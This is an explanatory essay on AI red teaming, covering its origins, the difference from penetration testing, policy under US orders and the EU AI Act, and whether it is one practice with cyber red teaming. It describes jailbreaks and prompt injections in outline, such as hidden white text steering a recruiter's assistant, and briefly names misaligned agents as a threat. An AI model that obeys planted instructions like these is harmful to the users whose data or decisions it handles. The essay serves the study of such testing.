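# AI red teaming as a shared practice of AI researchers and security professionals

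## What red teaming is and how it came to AI

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by acting as an adversary would, so that the people who build or run it learn where it fails. A tester may try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or plant a message that tricks an email assistant into forwarding its user's private emails. Most of this work is done by security professionals, who brought the name and the practice from defending computer networks, and machine learning researchers, who understand how models learn and why they go wrong.

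People in the field still disagree about what the term "red teaming" should cover. For example, *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many people use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means testing a system to find out what it can do.

### Red teams in war games and computer networks

The name comes from the US military. In their survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the underlying idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings. They date the formal use of the term to the 1960s, when American planners modelled Soviet behaviour by having a red team play the Soviet Union and a blue team play the United States. Separate teams help because people who write both sides of a conflict tend to give the enemy convenient moves. Security specialists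 adopted the terms a few decades later, according to Ray in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 Microsoft feature.

In general use, a red team is a group authorised to act as an adversary against a system or organisation so that its defenders learn where it fails. Cyber red teaming applies this to an organisation's networks, software and staff, and to its ability to detect an attack.

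That last item separates it from a penetration test, a search for as many exploitable weaknesses as possible within an agreed technical scope. Suppose a bank hires penetration testers to examine its internal network. It gives them a list of addresses and two weeks, tells its security staff that they are coming, and gets back a catalogue of weaknesses, such as a server that lacks a patch, another that still has the manufacturer's password, and accounts that can open files they should not. A red team at the same bank gets a goal instead, such as reaching the system that releases large payments. It may send a convincing email to a clerk, phone the help desk, or follow an employee into a branch. The team needs only one way in, and it leaves most of the weak servers alone because touching them might raise an alarm. Only a few managers know about the exercise. The bank learns less about its servers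 than from the catalogue, but much more about whether a determined thief would succeed.

Feffer and colleagues draw a similar contrast from the security literature, in which red teaming means modelling an adversary and mapping weaknesses from that adversary's point of view. They also repeat earlier writers' warning that a red team exercise "is not an audit". Staff who think they are being audited have a reason to keep quiet about the weak spots they know of, and the exercise loses some of its best information.

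Firms divide and name the stages of a cyber engagement differently, but the order is much the same everywhere:

1. Pre-engagement: client and testers agree on the goal, the scope and the dates, and the client signs an authorisation. Without it the same acts would be a crime.
2. Reconnaissance: the testers collect what an outsider could find out, such as staff names, the format of email addresses and the servers that face the internet.
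3. Initial access: they get a first foothold, often through a stolen password or an unpatched program.
4. Movement inside the network: they gain wider permissions and go from machine to machine while trying to stay unnoticed.
5. Action on the objective: they prove that they could have done the damage, for example with a screenshot of the payment system, and stop there.
6. Clean-up and reporting: they remove their tools, write up what they did and when, and go through the timeline with the defenders to see which steps anyone noticed.

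The first stage produces two documents that govern the rest of the exercise. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they could damage. For the bank, it might describe a patient, well-funded criminal gang with no insider, or a resentful employee with a valid login. These attackers require quite different tests. The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what the testers may touch, which methods they may use and when they must stop. They might rule out employees' private phones, forbid any real transfer of money, and name the person who can call off the exercise at any hour.

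The two documents also determine what the bank can conclude from the result. If the red team fails to reach the payment system, the bank has reason to feel safer from that attacker, using those methods, in that period, but it has learnt little about other attackers.

### What an attack on a language model looks like

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. It receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any document the application fetches as one sequence. The model has learnt in training to treat some of this text as instructions and some as material to work on, but no hard boundary in the software separates the two, and much of AI red teaming exploits this.

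A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The user might put a forbidden request in a story, ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or lead up to the request with harmless-looking questions. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that early jailbreakers asked for drug recipes and instructions for stealing cars because these were an easy proof of concept. He said attackers also use jailbreaks for ordinary security exploits, such as getting an application to delete tables from a database.

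A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often inside a document it reads, that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The attacker need not be the user. For example, a job applicant could include a line in white letters on a white page telling a recruiter's AI assistant to rank that applicant first. The recruiter would not notice the line, and the applicant would not have to break into any system. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, suggested in IST's *Rapid Reaction* (2026) that prompt injection may not fit existing legal frameworks, because the attack travels in content that the model retrieves and involves no direct intrusion.

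Developers surround a model with guardrails, which are filters, instructions or checks that block unwanted inputs or outputs. Testers therefore have to decide whether to attack the model alone or with its guardrails in place. A successful attack can do more harm when the model is part of an agent, a system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A fooled agent might send money to an attacker, for example, rather than just give a bad answer.

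These attacks also differ from most break-ins because their results vary from one attempt to the next. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which organises rewards for people who report flaws, said in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that the same attack on an AI system may succeed once in a hundred attempts, or ninety times. Testers therefore can't rule out an attack after one failure, or tell from one success how often users would encounter the problem.

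### From spam filters to the 2018 proposal

People were attacking machine learning systems well before chatbots existed, and email spammers were among the first to do so for profit. A simple learned spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word appeared mostly in spam and negative if it appeared mostly in ordinary mail. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Spammers could beat the filter by misspelling words with high positive weights, so that it no longer recognised them, and by adding innocent words whose negative weights lowered the total. The filter still worked as designed, but its weights became unreliable because they were based on mail whose senders were not yet trying to fool it.

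Adversarial machine learning, the research field that grew up around such problems, studies attacks on learned models and defences against them. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that academics had been warning since 2002 that AI systems lacked security by design. He also described the field's best-known demonstration, in which researchers altered a picture of a panda so that an image classifier took it for a gibbon. By his account, industry was unconcerned, and most companies did not believe the problem applied to their own systems.

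The step from studying attacks to organising red teams came from people who wanted AI researchers and security professionals to work together. In February 2017 the University of Oxford hosted a two-day workshop on malicious uses of AI, attended by researchers from AI laboratories and specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), recommended that AI developers adopt good practices from fields with longer experience of dangerous technology, especially computer security. It gave extensive use of red teaming as an example of a practice that the workshop participants considered clearly valuable. The report was an early example of the collaboration it recommended, as its 26 authors included OpenAI staff and two people from Endgame, a security company.

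They had in mind something close to red teaming in security. A team of security experts, members of the host organisation, or both would plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and a blue team might respond. They considered two areas especially suitable. One was the use of AI in cyberattack and defence, where many of the feared scenarios were still hypothetical and an exercise could show how much skill a given attack took in practice. The other was adversarial machine learning, where they thought theory was far ahead of practice, because many papers showed that models were vulnerable but the systematic testing of AI systems in real use "has only just begun". They suggested building on CleverHans, a shared software library of attacks, and a 2017 competition at a leading machine learning conference.

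Brundage and colleagues were unsure whether red team exercises could find most of the serious vulnerabilities in AI systems, because these systems may offer too many points of attack. This concern is more manageable for a bank, whose network has a finite number of entry points, than for a language model, which accepts any text anyone can write.

### The 2020 proposal and the first company teams

Two years later, many of the same people returned to the subject with a different purpose. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examined how an AI company could give outsiders grounds to believe its claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. Published principles did not provide those grounds, because outsiders could not check whether the company followed them. The paper recommended ten mechanisms, including red teaming, third-party audits, rewards for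 people who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incidents. A red team finds flaws, and its existence is also evidence that the developer takes flaws seriously. Brundage, Avin and colleagues cautioned, however, that knowing a laboratory has a red team should raise trust only to the extent that effective practices exist and the laboratory demonstrably uses them.

Brundage and colleagues also made a more unusual suggestion, a community of AI red teaming professionals from different organisations. It would concentrate on some well-defined part of AI, publish good practice, work through case studies together, hold workshops on new problems and argue for policies that make red teaming more effective. They suggested this partly because few AI developers had expertise in threat modelling or adversarial machine learning. A shared group could spread the cost and give smaller firms access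 to testers they could not afford to employ. People who saw many systems would also notice attacks that recur across them. Brundage and colleagues cited the ATT&CK knowledge base as a precedent from security. It is run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and catalogues the tactics of real attackers for anyone to use.

They saw two obstacles. Companies in highly competitive fields, such as self-driving cars, have the most to gain from pooling what they know, but also the strongest reasons to keep it secret. And a community that trains everyone in the same methods may overlook the same things, giving its members a false sense of security. As a fallback for firms unwilling to test together, the paper suggested shared outlets for information that nobody needs to protect.

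Security people interested in AI already had an informal community. In a post on the site of the AI Village, a group that meets at the hacker convention DEF CON, a writer who publishes as sarajayneterp used the name "MLsec" for the overlap between machine learning and information security. She divided the work into attacking systems with AI, defending them with AI, and attacking the AI itself. Her example of the last was Tay, a chatbot that groups of users had turned racist by feeding it poisoned messages. She wanted practitioners to work out for themselves how far a test may go and how to disclose its findings, as people in information security had had to do.

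Microsoft seems to have had the first dedicated AI red team inside a company. Siva Kumar, who founded it, called it the industry's first red team with a focus on AI, and no other source here contradicts him. Accounts differ on the year it was founded, but the first-hand evidence mostly supports 2018. Microsoft gave that year in a 2023 description of the team and again in Microsoft (2025), which published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. Siva Kumar has also written under his own name that he founded the team in 2018. CSO Online, which interviewed him, gives 2019, as does a version of Ray's feature on the site of ABES, the Brazilian software industry association. Microsoft's own page for the feature gives 2018, and the 2019 date in the ABES version may come from an earlier wording of that page.

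The field was tiny at first. Siva Kumar told CSO Online of a running joke that everyone who had worked in AI red teaming would fit on a 14-foot catamaran. In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote that a growing number of industry laboratories had dedicated red teams, but that their methods were still at an early stage. That October, Microsoft worked with MITRE and partners in industry and academia to release a matrix of threats to machine learning systems, written for security analysts who had to detect and respond to such attacks. These early efforts mostly treated a model as another asset to protect from theft, manipulation or failure.

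### Language models and the turn to harmful output

In 2022 two papers on language models changed what most people meant by red teaming. Both used the term to mean searching for the conditions under which a model would say something offensive, dangerous or otherwise harmful, rather than searching for a way into a network.

Perez and colleagues, working with DeepMind's model Gopher, used other language models as testers. One model wrote questions faster than any human team could, the target answered them, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged the offensive answers. A failure counted only if the classifier flagged it. Feffer and colleagues point out that such classifiers are trained on existing collections of abusive conversation, which contain only certain kinds of offence, so replies that are harmful in other ways are missed. They also note that this kind of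 testing usually requires full access to the model's internal parameters, which in practice only the developer and people the developer trusts have.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic instead paid crowdworkers to attack the company's early models by hand. They then released all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models with them. This was a real contribution, since developers in the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined otherwise published only some or none of their examples of harmful behaviour. The incentives were a weakness, because crowdworkers with limited time tended to return to subjects where they could easily get harmful answers. The collection could therefore include many successful attacks but few that tested the harder and perhaps more serious risks.

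Compared with the bank example, both studies lack things a security professional would expect. Nobody gained access to anything, and no defenders were on watch. The "adversary" might be a bored teenager, or a user who meant no harm and got a vile answer anyway. But the wider aim was not entirely new. The 2018 report had already mentioned "safety issues" as well as security vulnerabilities. The 2020 paper had noted that red teams could assess various properties of AI systems, though it covered only safety and security because those were the fields its authors knew. The 2022 papers added a worked method and a large set of results in which failure meant a harmful sentence.

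Industry soon adopted a broader meaning of the term. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that red teaming had expanded to cover the generation of harmful content as well as security weaknesses, and failures that ordinary users encounter as well as those that attackers cause. By then, its red team had combined with colleagues who studied the social harms of AI. AI researchers and security professionals disagree about whether work this broad is still a single practice.

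### The 2023 executive order and the work at NIST

The term "red teaming" had already broadened in meaning by the time the US government adopted it. In August 2023, thousands of visitors to DEF CON had the chance to attack models from several companies. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in which Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red teaming. The order defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers.

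The order's wording is very close to that of the 2020 paper, in which Brundage and colleagues defined a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. Both texts also mention dedicated red teams and their adversarial outlook or methods. Although the definition has its roots in security, the order, issued three and a half years after the paper, lists harmful or discriminatory outputs first among its examples of flaws, followed by unforeseen behaviour, limitations and the risks of misuse. Theft of the model or a break-in through it would fall under "vulnerabilities", but neither appears among the examples.

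President Biden's executive order on AI gave red teaming two roles in policy. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry in the interest of national security, to place requirements on some developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications. These companies had to notify the government when they trained a model that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. According to the White House summary quoted in The CyberWire's *Red teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI executive order*, they also had to share the results of all their red team safety tests. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to write guidelines for those tests.

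Companies had to report on a kind of test for which no standard yet existed. Within a day of the signing, some security specialists feared that policymakers were relying too heavily on red teams to deal with every problem of AI safety and security, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (2023). Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming in the military and in business, told IEEE Spectrum that red teaming is meant to find weaknesses and then fix them, and that if the system changes too fast in the meantime, the testers are "just chasing the past".

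NIST went about its task by consultation. In February 2024 the Department of Commerce set up a consortium of more than 200 organisations under NIST, with guidelines for red teaming among its jobs. The same month Carnegie Mellon University brought together people from government, companies and universities to help with them, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records what they discussed. Hoda Heidari, a professor there and a co-author of the survey by Feffer and colleagues, presented a list of things that an exercise should settle. Much of it is the pre-engagement stage of a cyber engagement, translated for AI:

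- Before the exercise, the organisers state exactly what they are testing (which version of the model, with which guardrails, alone or inside a larger system), the threat model, the particular vulnerability they are looking for, how they will judge success, and who is on the team and why.
- During it, they record how much time and computing power the testers have and whether a real adversary would have as much, what instructions the testers received, what access they have to the model and which tools they may use.
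- Afterwards, they decide who sees the report and who can verify it, whether the approach worked by the standard set at the start, and whether a blue team will propose repairs.

The exercises that Heidari's team studied show why the first group is needed. Their threat models were often as vague as "harmful" behaviour or risks to national security. Developers apparently kept them vague in the hope that testers would cover everything, but according to Carnegie Mellon University this can backfire and draw effort towards whatever is easiest to explore. This is the crowdworkers' problem again, and a security team would recognise it as the result of starting an engagement without a goal.

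A red team report can't claim that a system is generically "safe." According to MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a set of recommendations to the US government, a system that has been red teamed and repaired is "safer" in the areas that the testers investigated. MITRE also recommended that the government publish red team reports where appropriate. In July 2024 NIST published a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The companion covers generative AI and includes red teaming among its suggested actions, which are voluntary for companies.

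NIST's AI centre later began doing its own testing, using public competitions in a research collaboration with the AI security company Gray Swan. NIST reports that attacks which worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. This finding can help red teams decide where to focus their effort.

### What the rules now require

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which ended the duty to share red team results. CSO Online wrote that this left the development of standards largely to industry and voluntary frameworks. The US government has since moved back towards testing, but without making it compulsory. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a review by the law firm Slaughter and May, finds no single, comprehensive federal law on AI. It also reports that state legislators had introduced more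 than 1,800 bills on AI by July 2026, and that Colorado, California, New York and Texas have passed laws that regulate AI by level of risk.

The main federal text is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the government gets no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order focuses mainly on what models can do in cyberattacks, and the assessment includes classified benchmarking, which means measuring models against secret tests.

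Jennifer Tang of IST thinks benchmarks may give useful insight into a model's capabilities before release but miss failures that appear only in operation, when the model interacts with outside systems and tools. A cyber red team, which works on the whole organisation, would look for those failures.

Executives of six leading companies took a further voluntary step on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord commits them to internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The public body best placed to check these promises is the government's AI testing centre. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found in November that the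 centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Federal policy encourages American developers to do adversarial testing, and some state laws may touch on it, but no general federal law requires it.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The obligation has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market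 by then have until August 2027 to comply. The article does not specify how large a test must be, what skills the testers need or what result would be bad enough to hold back a model. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives more detail on evaluation.

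## Whether AI and cyber red teaming are one practice

If AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming, a company can have its security team test a new chatbot, perhaps with a machine learning specialist added. The company needs a second team, with its own methods and its own way of reporting flaws, if AI red teaming is a separate practice that borrowed the name. The distinction also affects whether a chatbot's harmful sentence counts as a red team finding or is another group's responsibility.

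### What the published papers report

The most detailed case for a single practice comes from Carnegie Mellon University. In the position paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, meaning that AI is the latest technology security testers have to learn. Much of their evidence comes from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a systematic review of research papers that the university's Software Engineering Institute published the same year. Six of the seven people who wrote the review also wrote the position paper, and three of them had worked on the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues. The three works therefore show how one group's thinking developed and do not independently confirm each other.

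Sinha and colleagues reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and compared which stages of an engagement the two sets mention. Every AI paper described exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. No AI paper reported pre-engagement, scanning (probing machines to see which services they run), vulnerability analysis (working out which of those services have a usable flaw) or exploiting ordinary software.

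Adversa AI, an AI security company, gives further counts from the review in an August 2025 blog post, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. It reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks, in which the tester types the attack into the model. About 5% looked at the databases from which models retrieve documents, and 1% looked at training data. Testers who use only direct prompts would never try the white text in a job application that fools a recruiter's assistant. These second-hand figures need some caution because the post also puts the share of jailbreaking at 85% and does not explain why this differs from 93 of 99, which is 94%.

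All these numbers describe only what people chose to publish. A machine learning paper usually presents a new attack, and its writers have little reason to mention a contract or a list of permitted targets, which may not exist if they attacked a model on their own computers. Security firms have reason to keep their work private, since few clients want the public to read how someone broke into their systems. A bank's red team could have spent a year attacking the bank's AI assistant without the work appearing in any of the 69 cyber papers. Feffer and colleagues faced the same limit in their survey and warned that companies may use evaluation techniques they do not make public.

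The labels probably also explain part of the split. Papers about AI red teaming almost always describe attacks on an AI component, because that is what the term means. The absence of pre-engagement and scanning is more informative, since AI red teaming could include both stages.

At least one published case shows an AI red team exploiting ordinary software, which the review did not find in any of its 99 papers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team tested an AI application that processed video and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The copy had a flaw that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests, often to internal machines that outsiders cannot reach. The review is good evidence that the two research literatures developed separately, but much weaker evidence about what working teams do.

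### The argument for a single practice

Sinha and colleagues consider imitating real attackers the defining feature of red teaming. Someone who wants a company's customer records does not care whether they come out through the language model or through a badly configured server next to it. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that a team that tests only the model, or only the ordinary software, is not imitating a real attacker. The FFmpeg flaw supports their argument, because a tester who only wrote prompts would probably have missed it.

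The same reasoning counts against some research on jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain something that a web search would turn up in a minute, it has given the attacker very little. Sinha and colleagues cite critics who say that researchers ignore such easier routes, don't state their threat models and compete for small gains in attack success rates.

Their next premise is that AI systems consist largely of ordinary software. A chatbot, a self-driving car or an agent has one or more models inside many layers of conventional code. Sinha and colleagues expect vulnerabilities in complex systems to come from how these parts depend on each other. When a planted message tricks an email assistant into forwarding private emails, the damage also depends on a mail tool that sends anything to anyone without asking. Engineers who can't fix the model might still stop the attack by making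 the tool ask the user for confirmation. More generally, a system can be unsafe even if each part is safe on its own, and designers can use the right controls to build a secure system from insecure parts.

This premise accurately describes how people build AI products, but it is less informative about where failures start. Sinha and colleagues do not report how many real failures came from each source. In a companion chatbot, where conversation is nearly the whole service, the model could cause most of the harm even if the product also contains a large amount of ordinary code.

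The last premise is practical. Sinha and colleagues name four things that AI red teaming lacks and match each with something security professionals already have:

- For formal procedures, security has rules of engagement.
- For realistic imitation of attackers, it has structured threat modelling.
- For responsible reporting of flaws, it has coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom of telling those who can fix a flaw privately and publishing after an agreed time.
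- For mature tools, it has shared collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which let a tester use many attack programs together.

Sinha and colleagues think it will be easier, faster and cheaper to extend existing cyber red teaming practices than to start again. They add that cyber red teaming has adapted to large changes before, including the spread of the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

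The gap in tools seems to have lasted. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) write in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that testers still spend weeks assembling attacks and the programs that score them, and have to rebuild the whole setup when the results fall short. All three work for Dreadnode, an AI security company, and were introducing an agent to do this assembly, so they had a reason to describe the existing tools as clumsy. But their account agrees with that of Sinha and colleagues, who found a year earlier that most AI red teaming tools were research code that nobody regularly maintained.

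The comparison with earlier technologies is the weakest step in Sinha and colleagues' argument. The internet and cloud services changed where software ran and who could reach it, but people still wrote that software as instructions that others could read. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour that way. Sinha and colleagues also report no exercise in which a cyber team with added AI expertise found more than separate teams did. Such an exercise would be the natural way to test their argument.

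They advise today's cyber teams to adapt to the work by learning to test systems that behave differently from one run to the next, and to consult outside specialists where necessary, such as psychologists on harm to users' mental health and virologists on biological weapons.

### A case with no attacker

A woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask a pharmacy's chatbot what to take for a sore knee, and it might recommend ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. This can happen even if she doesn't try to trick the chatbot, nobody breaks into a system, and every server is patched.

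Sinha and colleagues allow for such a case. They sort the risks of AI into layers, with familiar security risks at the centre, technical risks specific to models around them, and "socio-technical" risks, which involve people and society, on the outside. They acknowledge that cyber red teaming has mostly dealt with harm to organisations. But a client can put other harms in scope before the engagement, and the team should then bring in people who understand them. The pharmacy could therefore ask the team to test whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Security procedures would help, because the written agreement would state which medicines and which patients matter most, and the report would go to someone who could change the chatbot.

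The main activity fits less well. Sinha and colleagues want testers to profile threat actors using intelligence about real attacks, but there is no threat actor here. The testers would need to profile ordinary customers, including what they ask, what they forget to mention and how likely they are to follow the answer. The pharmacy's complaints and chat records would be more useful than reports on criminal gangs. The argument for a single practice is therefore much stronger for attacks on AI systems than for the harm these systems do in normal use.

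### The argument that AI failures differ in kind

Some people in the field think AI and cyber red teaming should each concentrate on their own problems. According to Sinha and colleagues, supporters of this view want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward programmes with different rules. They also fear that putting AI red teaming under cybersecurity will impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast.

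Practitioners' publications make similar claims. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* says that AI red teaming differs fundamentally from traditional security work and looks for harmful behaviour and misuse as well as vulnerabilities. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* says that red teaming as security professionals understand it is inadequate for AI, which can fail in more ways and requires broader techniques and skills.

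Sinha and colleagues oppose this view, but their paper offers some of the best support for it. They write that common software vulnerabilities tend to result from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a program that accepts input without checking it. A programmer can correct the faulty line and repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. Models succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict, sometimes only in rare situations, and often nobody can explain why a particular failure happened. Many of the best-known flaws in models have no known patch. The pharmacy's developers might train the chatbot to give the right answer about warfarin, then find that it still recommends ibuprofen when a customer misspells the drug's name or mentioned it several messages earlier.

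Success is also harder to judge in AI red teaming. The bank's red team could show a screenshot of the payment system to prove it had got in. Medical advice from a model has to be read by someone with the right training, who can decide how dangerous it is and for whom, because a security tester might miss a danger that a pharmacist would notice.

Security habits could get in the way. Security professionals traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A team that files its findings under these three headings has no obvious place for the ibuprofen answer, because no secret has leaked, nobody has tampered with a record and the service is running normally. The team might put the finding in an appendix, or might never look for it because the usual stages of an engagement focus on servers and passwords.

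Some researchers worry about misaligned agents, which act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. Sinha and colleagues concede that this threat differs substantially from existing security threat models because the software itself is the adversary. They suggest that the closest parallel is the insider threat, such as an employee who misuses legitimate access. Security teams can start from what they know about insiders, though most of that knowledge concerns people.

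The history of AI red teaming also gives some support to those who consider it separate from cyber red teaming, because cyber red teaming is only one of its sources. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces public exercises on generative AI to the work of security professionals, which has military roots, and to technology companies' practice of enlisting ordinary users to help evaluate their systems. That practice grew out of public issues such as hacking and content moderation. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming inside organisations, similarly describes increasingly blurred boundaries between red teaming, content moderation and the auditing of algorithms.

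Sinha and colleagues reply that the systems have the same kind of vulnerabilities even if they differ in kind themselves, because an adversary takes the easiest route through both. This reply again relies on the premise about attackers, so it does not address the case of the woman with the sore knee.

Their point about whole systems is a better answer. Suppose the chatbot looks up drug interactions in a database, and the entry for warfarin is missing because a failed update removed it or an intruder deleted it. The customer reads the same dangerous sentence as before. A team that studied only the model might spend weeks retraining it even though it was working properly, and the next customer would get the same advice. A separate AI team would therefore need people who can trace a bad answer through ordinary software, just as a security team would need a pharmacist.

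In *AI Red Teaming: Applying Software TEVV for AI Evaluations* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency classifies AI red teaming as one part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the methods engineers use to check that software does what it should. The agency notes that these methods have improved software safety and security for more than four decades, and advises AI evaluators to build on them rather than recreate them. Software testing has always covered failures in normal use, so on this view the pharmacy should test for bad advice whether or not anyone might attack the chatbot.

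### Whether red teaming needs an adversary

One security specialist would exclude the warfarin case from red teaming. In the 2024 BSides Las Vegas keynote *"Secure AI" is 20 years old*, the organiser of DEF CON's 2023 Generative Red Team event complained about a new wave of "AI red teamers" who knew neither the history nor the purpose of the field. Some did brand-safety work, which makes it harder to get a model to say embarrassing things, and others did safety assessments, such as tests for bias. The speaker said neither was red teaming, because "there isn't an adversary", and admitted to having abused the term too, calling the DEF CON event "misnamed".

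The keynote speaker dated the first documented vulnerability in a machine learning model to 2004 and said that several teams had managed AI risks for more than a decade. The field had some new aspects, the speaker said, but was "not that different". Sinha and colleagues also see AI security as a continuation of older security work, but the speaker defines red teaming more strictly. They would let a client include social harms in an engagement, while the speaker would apparently give that work another name.

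On this definition, the pharmacy's problem belongs to safety testing, though it is no less serious. The distinction is useful because a company that knows its red team looks only for attackers also knows that someone else must check the medical advice. The risk is that the company assumes that having a red team means the advice has already been checked.

The boundary can be hard to apply in practice, however. If a rival planted false information in a document so that the chatbot would recommend ibuprofen, the same answer would become a red team finding. A tester who sees the dangerous answer may not know at first whether an attacker, a faulty database or the model's training produced it. Waiting to find the cause before reporting the danger would make little sense.

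Microsoft solves this with a common scheme for recording what its AI red team finds. The scheme has entries for the actor, the techniques, the weakness in the system and the effect, and the actor may be "adversarial or benign". The pharmacy's customer fits as a benign actor, and a pharmacist and a security engineer could record their findings in the same form. But this makes the adversary optional, and it is then hard to say what separates red teaming from any other search for failures.

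CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, written after the 2023 DEF CON event, reports a related objection. Some experts thought that attacking a model through its prompts was closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software beyond its normal limits, than to cyber red teaming. CSET also pointed out that defining red teaming around prompts leaves out AI systems that are not language models, such as those that do not accept questions in ordinary language. Its researchers returned to the conference a year later to see whether a consensus was emerging. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) reports that they found some clarity but still had questions about how to do red teaming and what it can achieve. The 2025 guide from OWASP, a volunteer security foundation, covers both the differences from traditional red teaming and the shared foundations, under separate headings.

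### A term too loose to assure safety

Feffer and colleagues are less concerned with which field the term belongs to than with what people think red teaming guarantees. They compared six known exercises, surveyed the research literature and analysed public comments sent to NIST. They found no consensus on the scope of AI red teaming, its structure or the criteria for judging it. Some organisations tested once, while others used the results of each round to choose what to examine next. Some recruited experts in law, health care or national security, and others used crowdworkers, conference visitors or language models.

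They accept that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea", a broad label for many ways of evaluating generative AI. They object to using it to answer every concern about safety, which they say "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They chose their six cases by searching for public reports and news stories, and they say that these do not represent the full range of practice. Their criticism therefore applies to red teaming as companies describe it in public, and some companies may do better work that they don't publish.

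The 2023 executive order defines AI red teaming broadly enough that the pharmacy in the warfarin case could commission a red team to look for failures like the ibuprofen answer. A red team that spent all its time trying to make the chatbot insult customers would also meet the definition. The pharmacy could truthfully announce after either exercise that a red team had tested its chatbot, and a customer reading the announcement could not tell which exercise had taken place.

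Feffer and colleagues offer a set of questions similar to the list Heidari presented in 2024, and the answers would show the difference. The pharmacy might have to say, for example, that two pharmacists had asked the chatbot about its 50 best-selling drugs, that one dangerous answer was enough to delay the launch, and that a named manager would decide when the chatbot was ready. An outsider could then judge the test without first deciding whether it counted as red teaming.

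Later work suggests that the looseness has continued. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* reports that practices vary widely, with few established standards, partly because the method is so flexible. *Red Teaming: Everything Everywhere All at Once* notes the complaint that red teaming has become "both everything and nothing".

A review from the technology company Infosys shows how this can affect the vocabulary. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) begins with ransomware and attacks on software suppliers, and presents red teaming as part of a cybersecurity strategy. To measure the results of testing an AI application, it classifies acceptable replies as "benign" and all others as "jailbreak". The ibuprofen answer would have to count as a jailbreak, although the customer never tried to bypass any safeguards.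 A security team that received this result might waste time looking for an attack, when the fault lay in how the chatbot handled an ordinary question.

### Questioning the plan as well as the model

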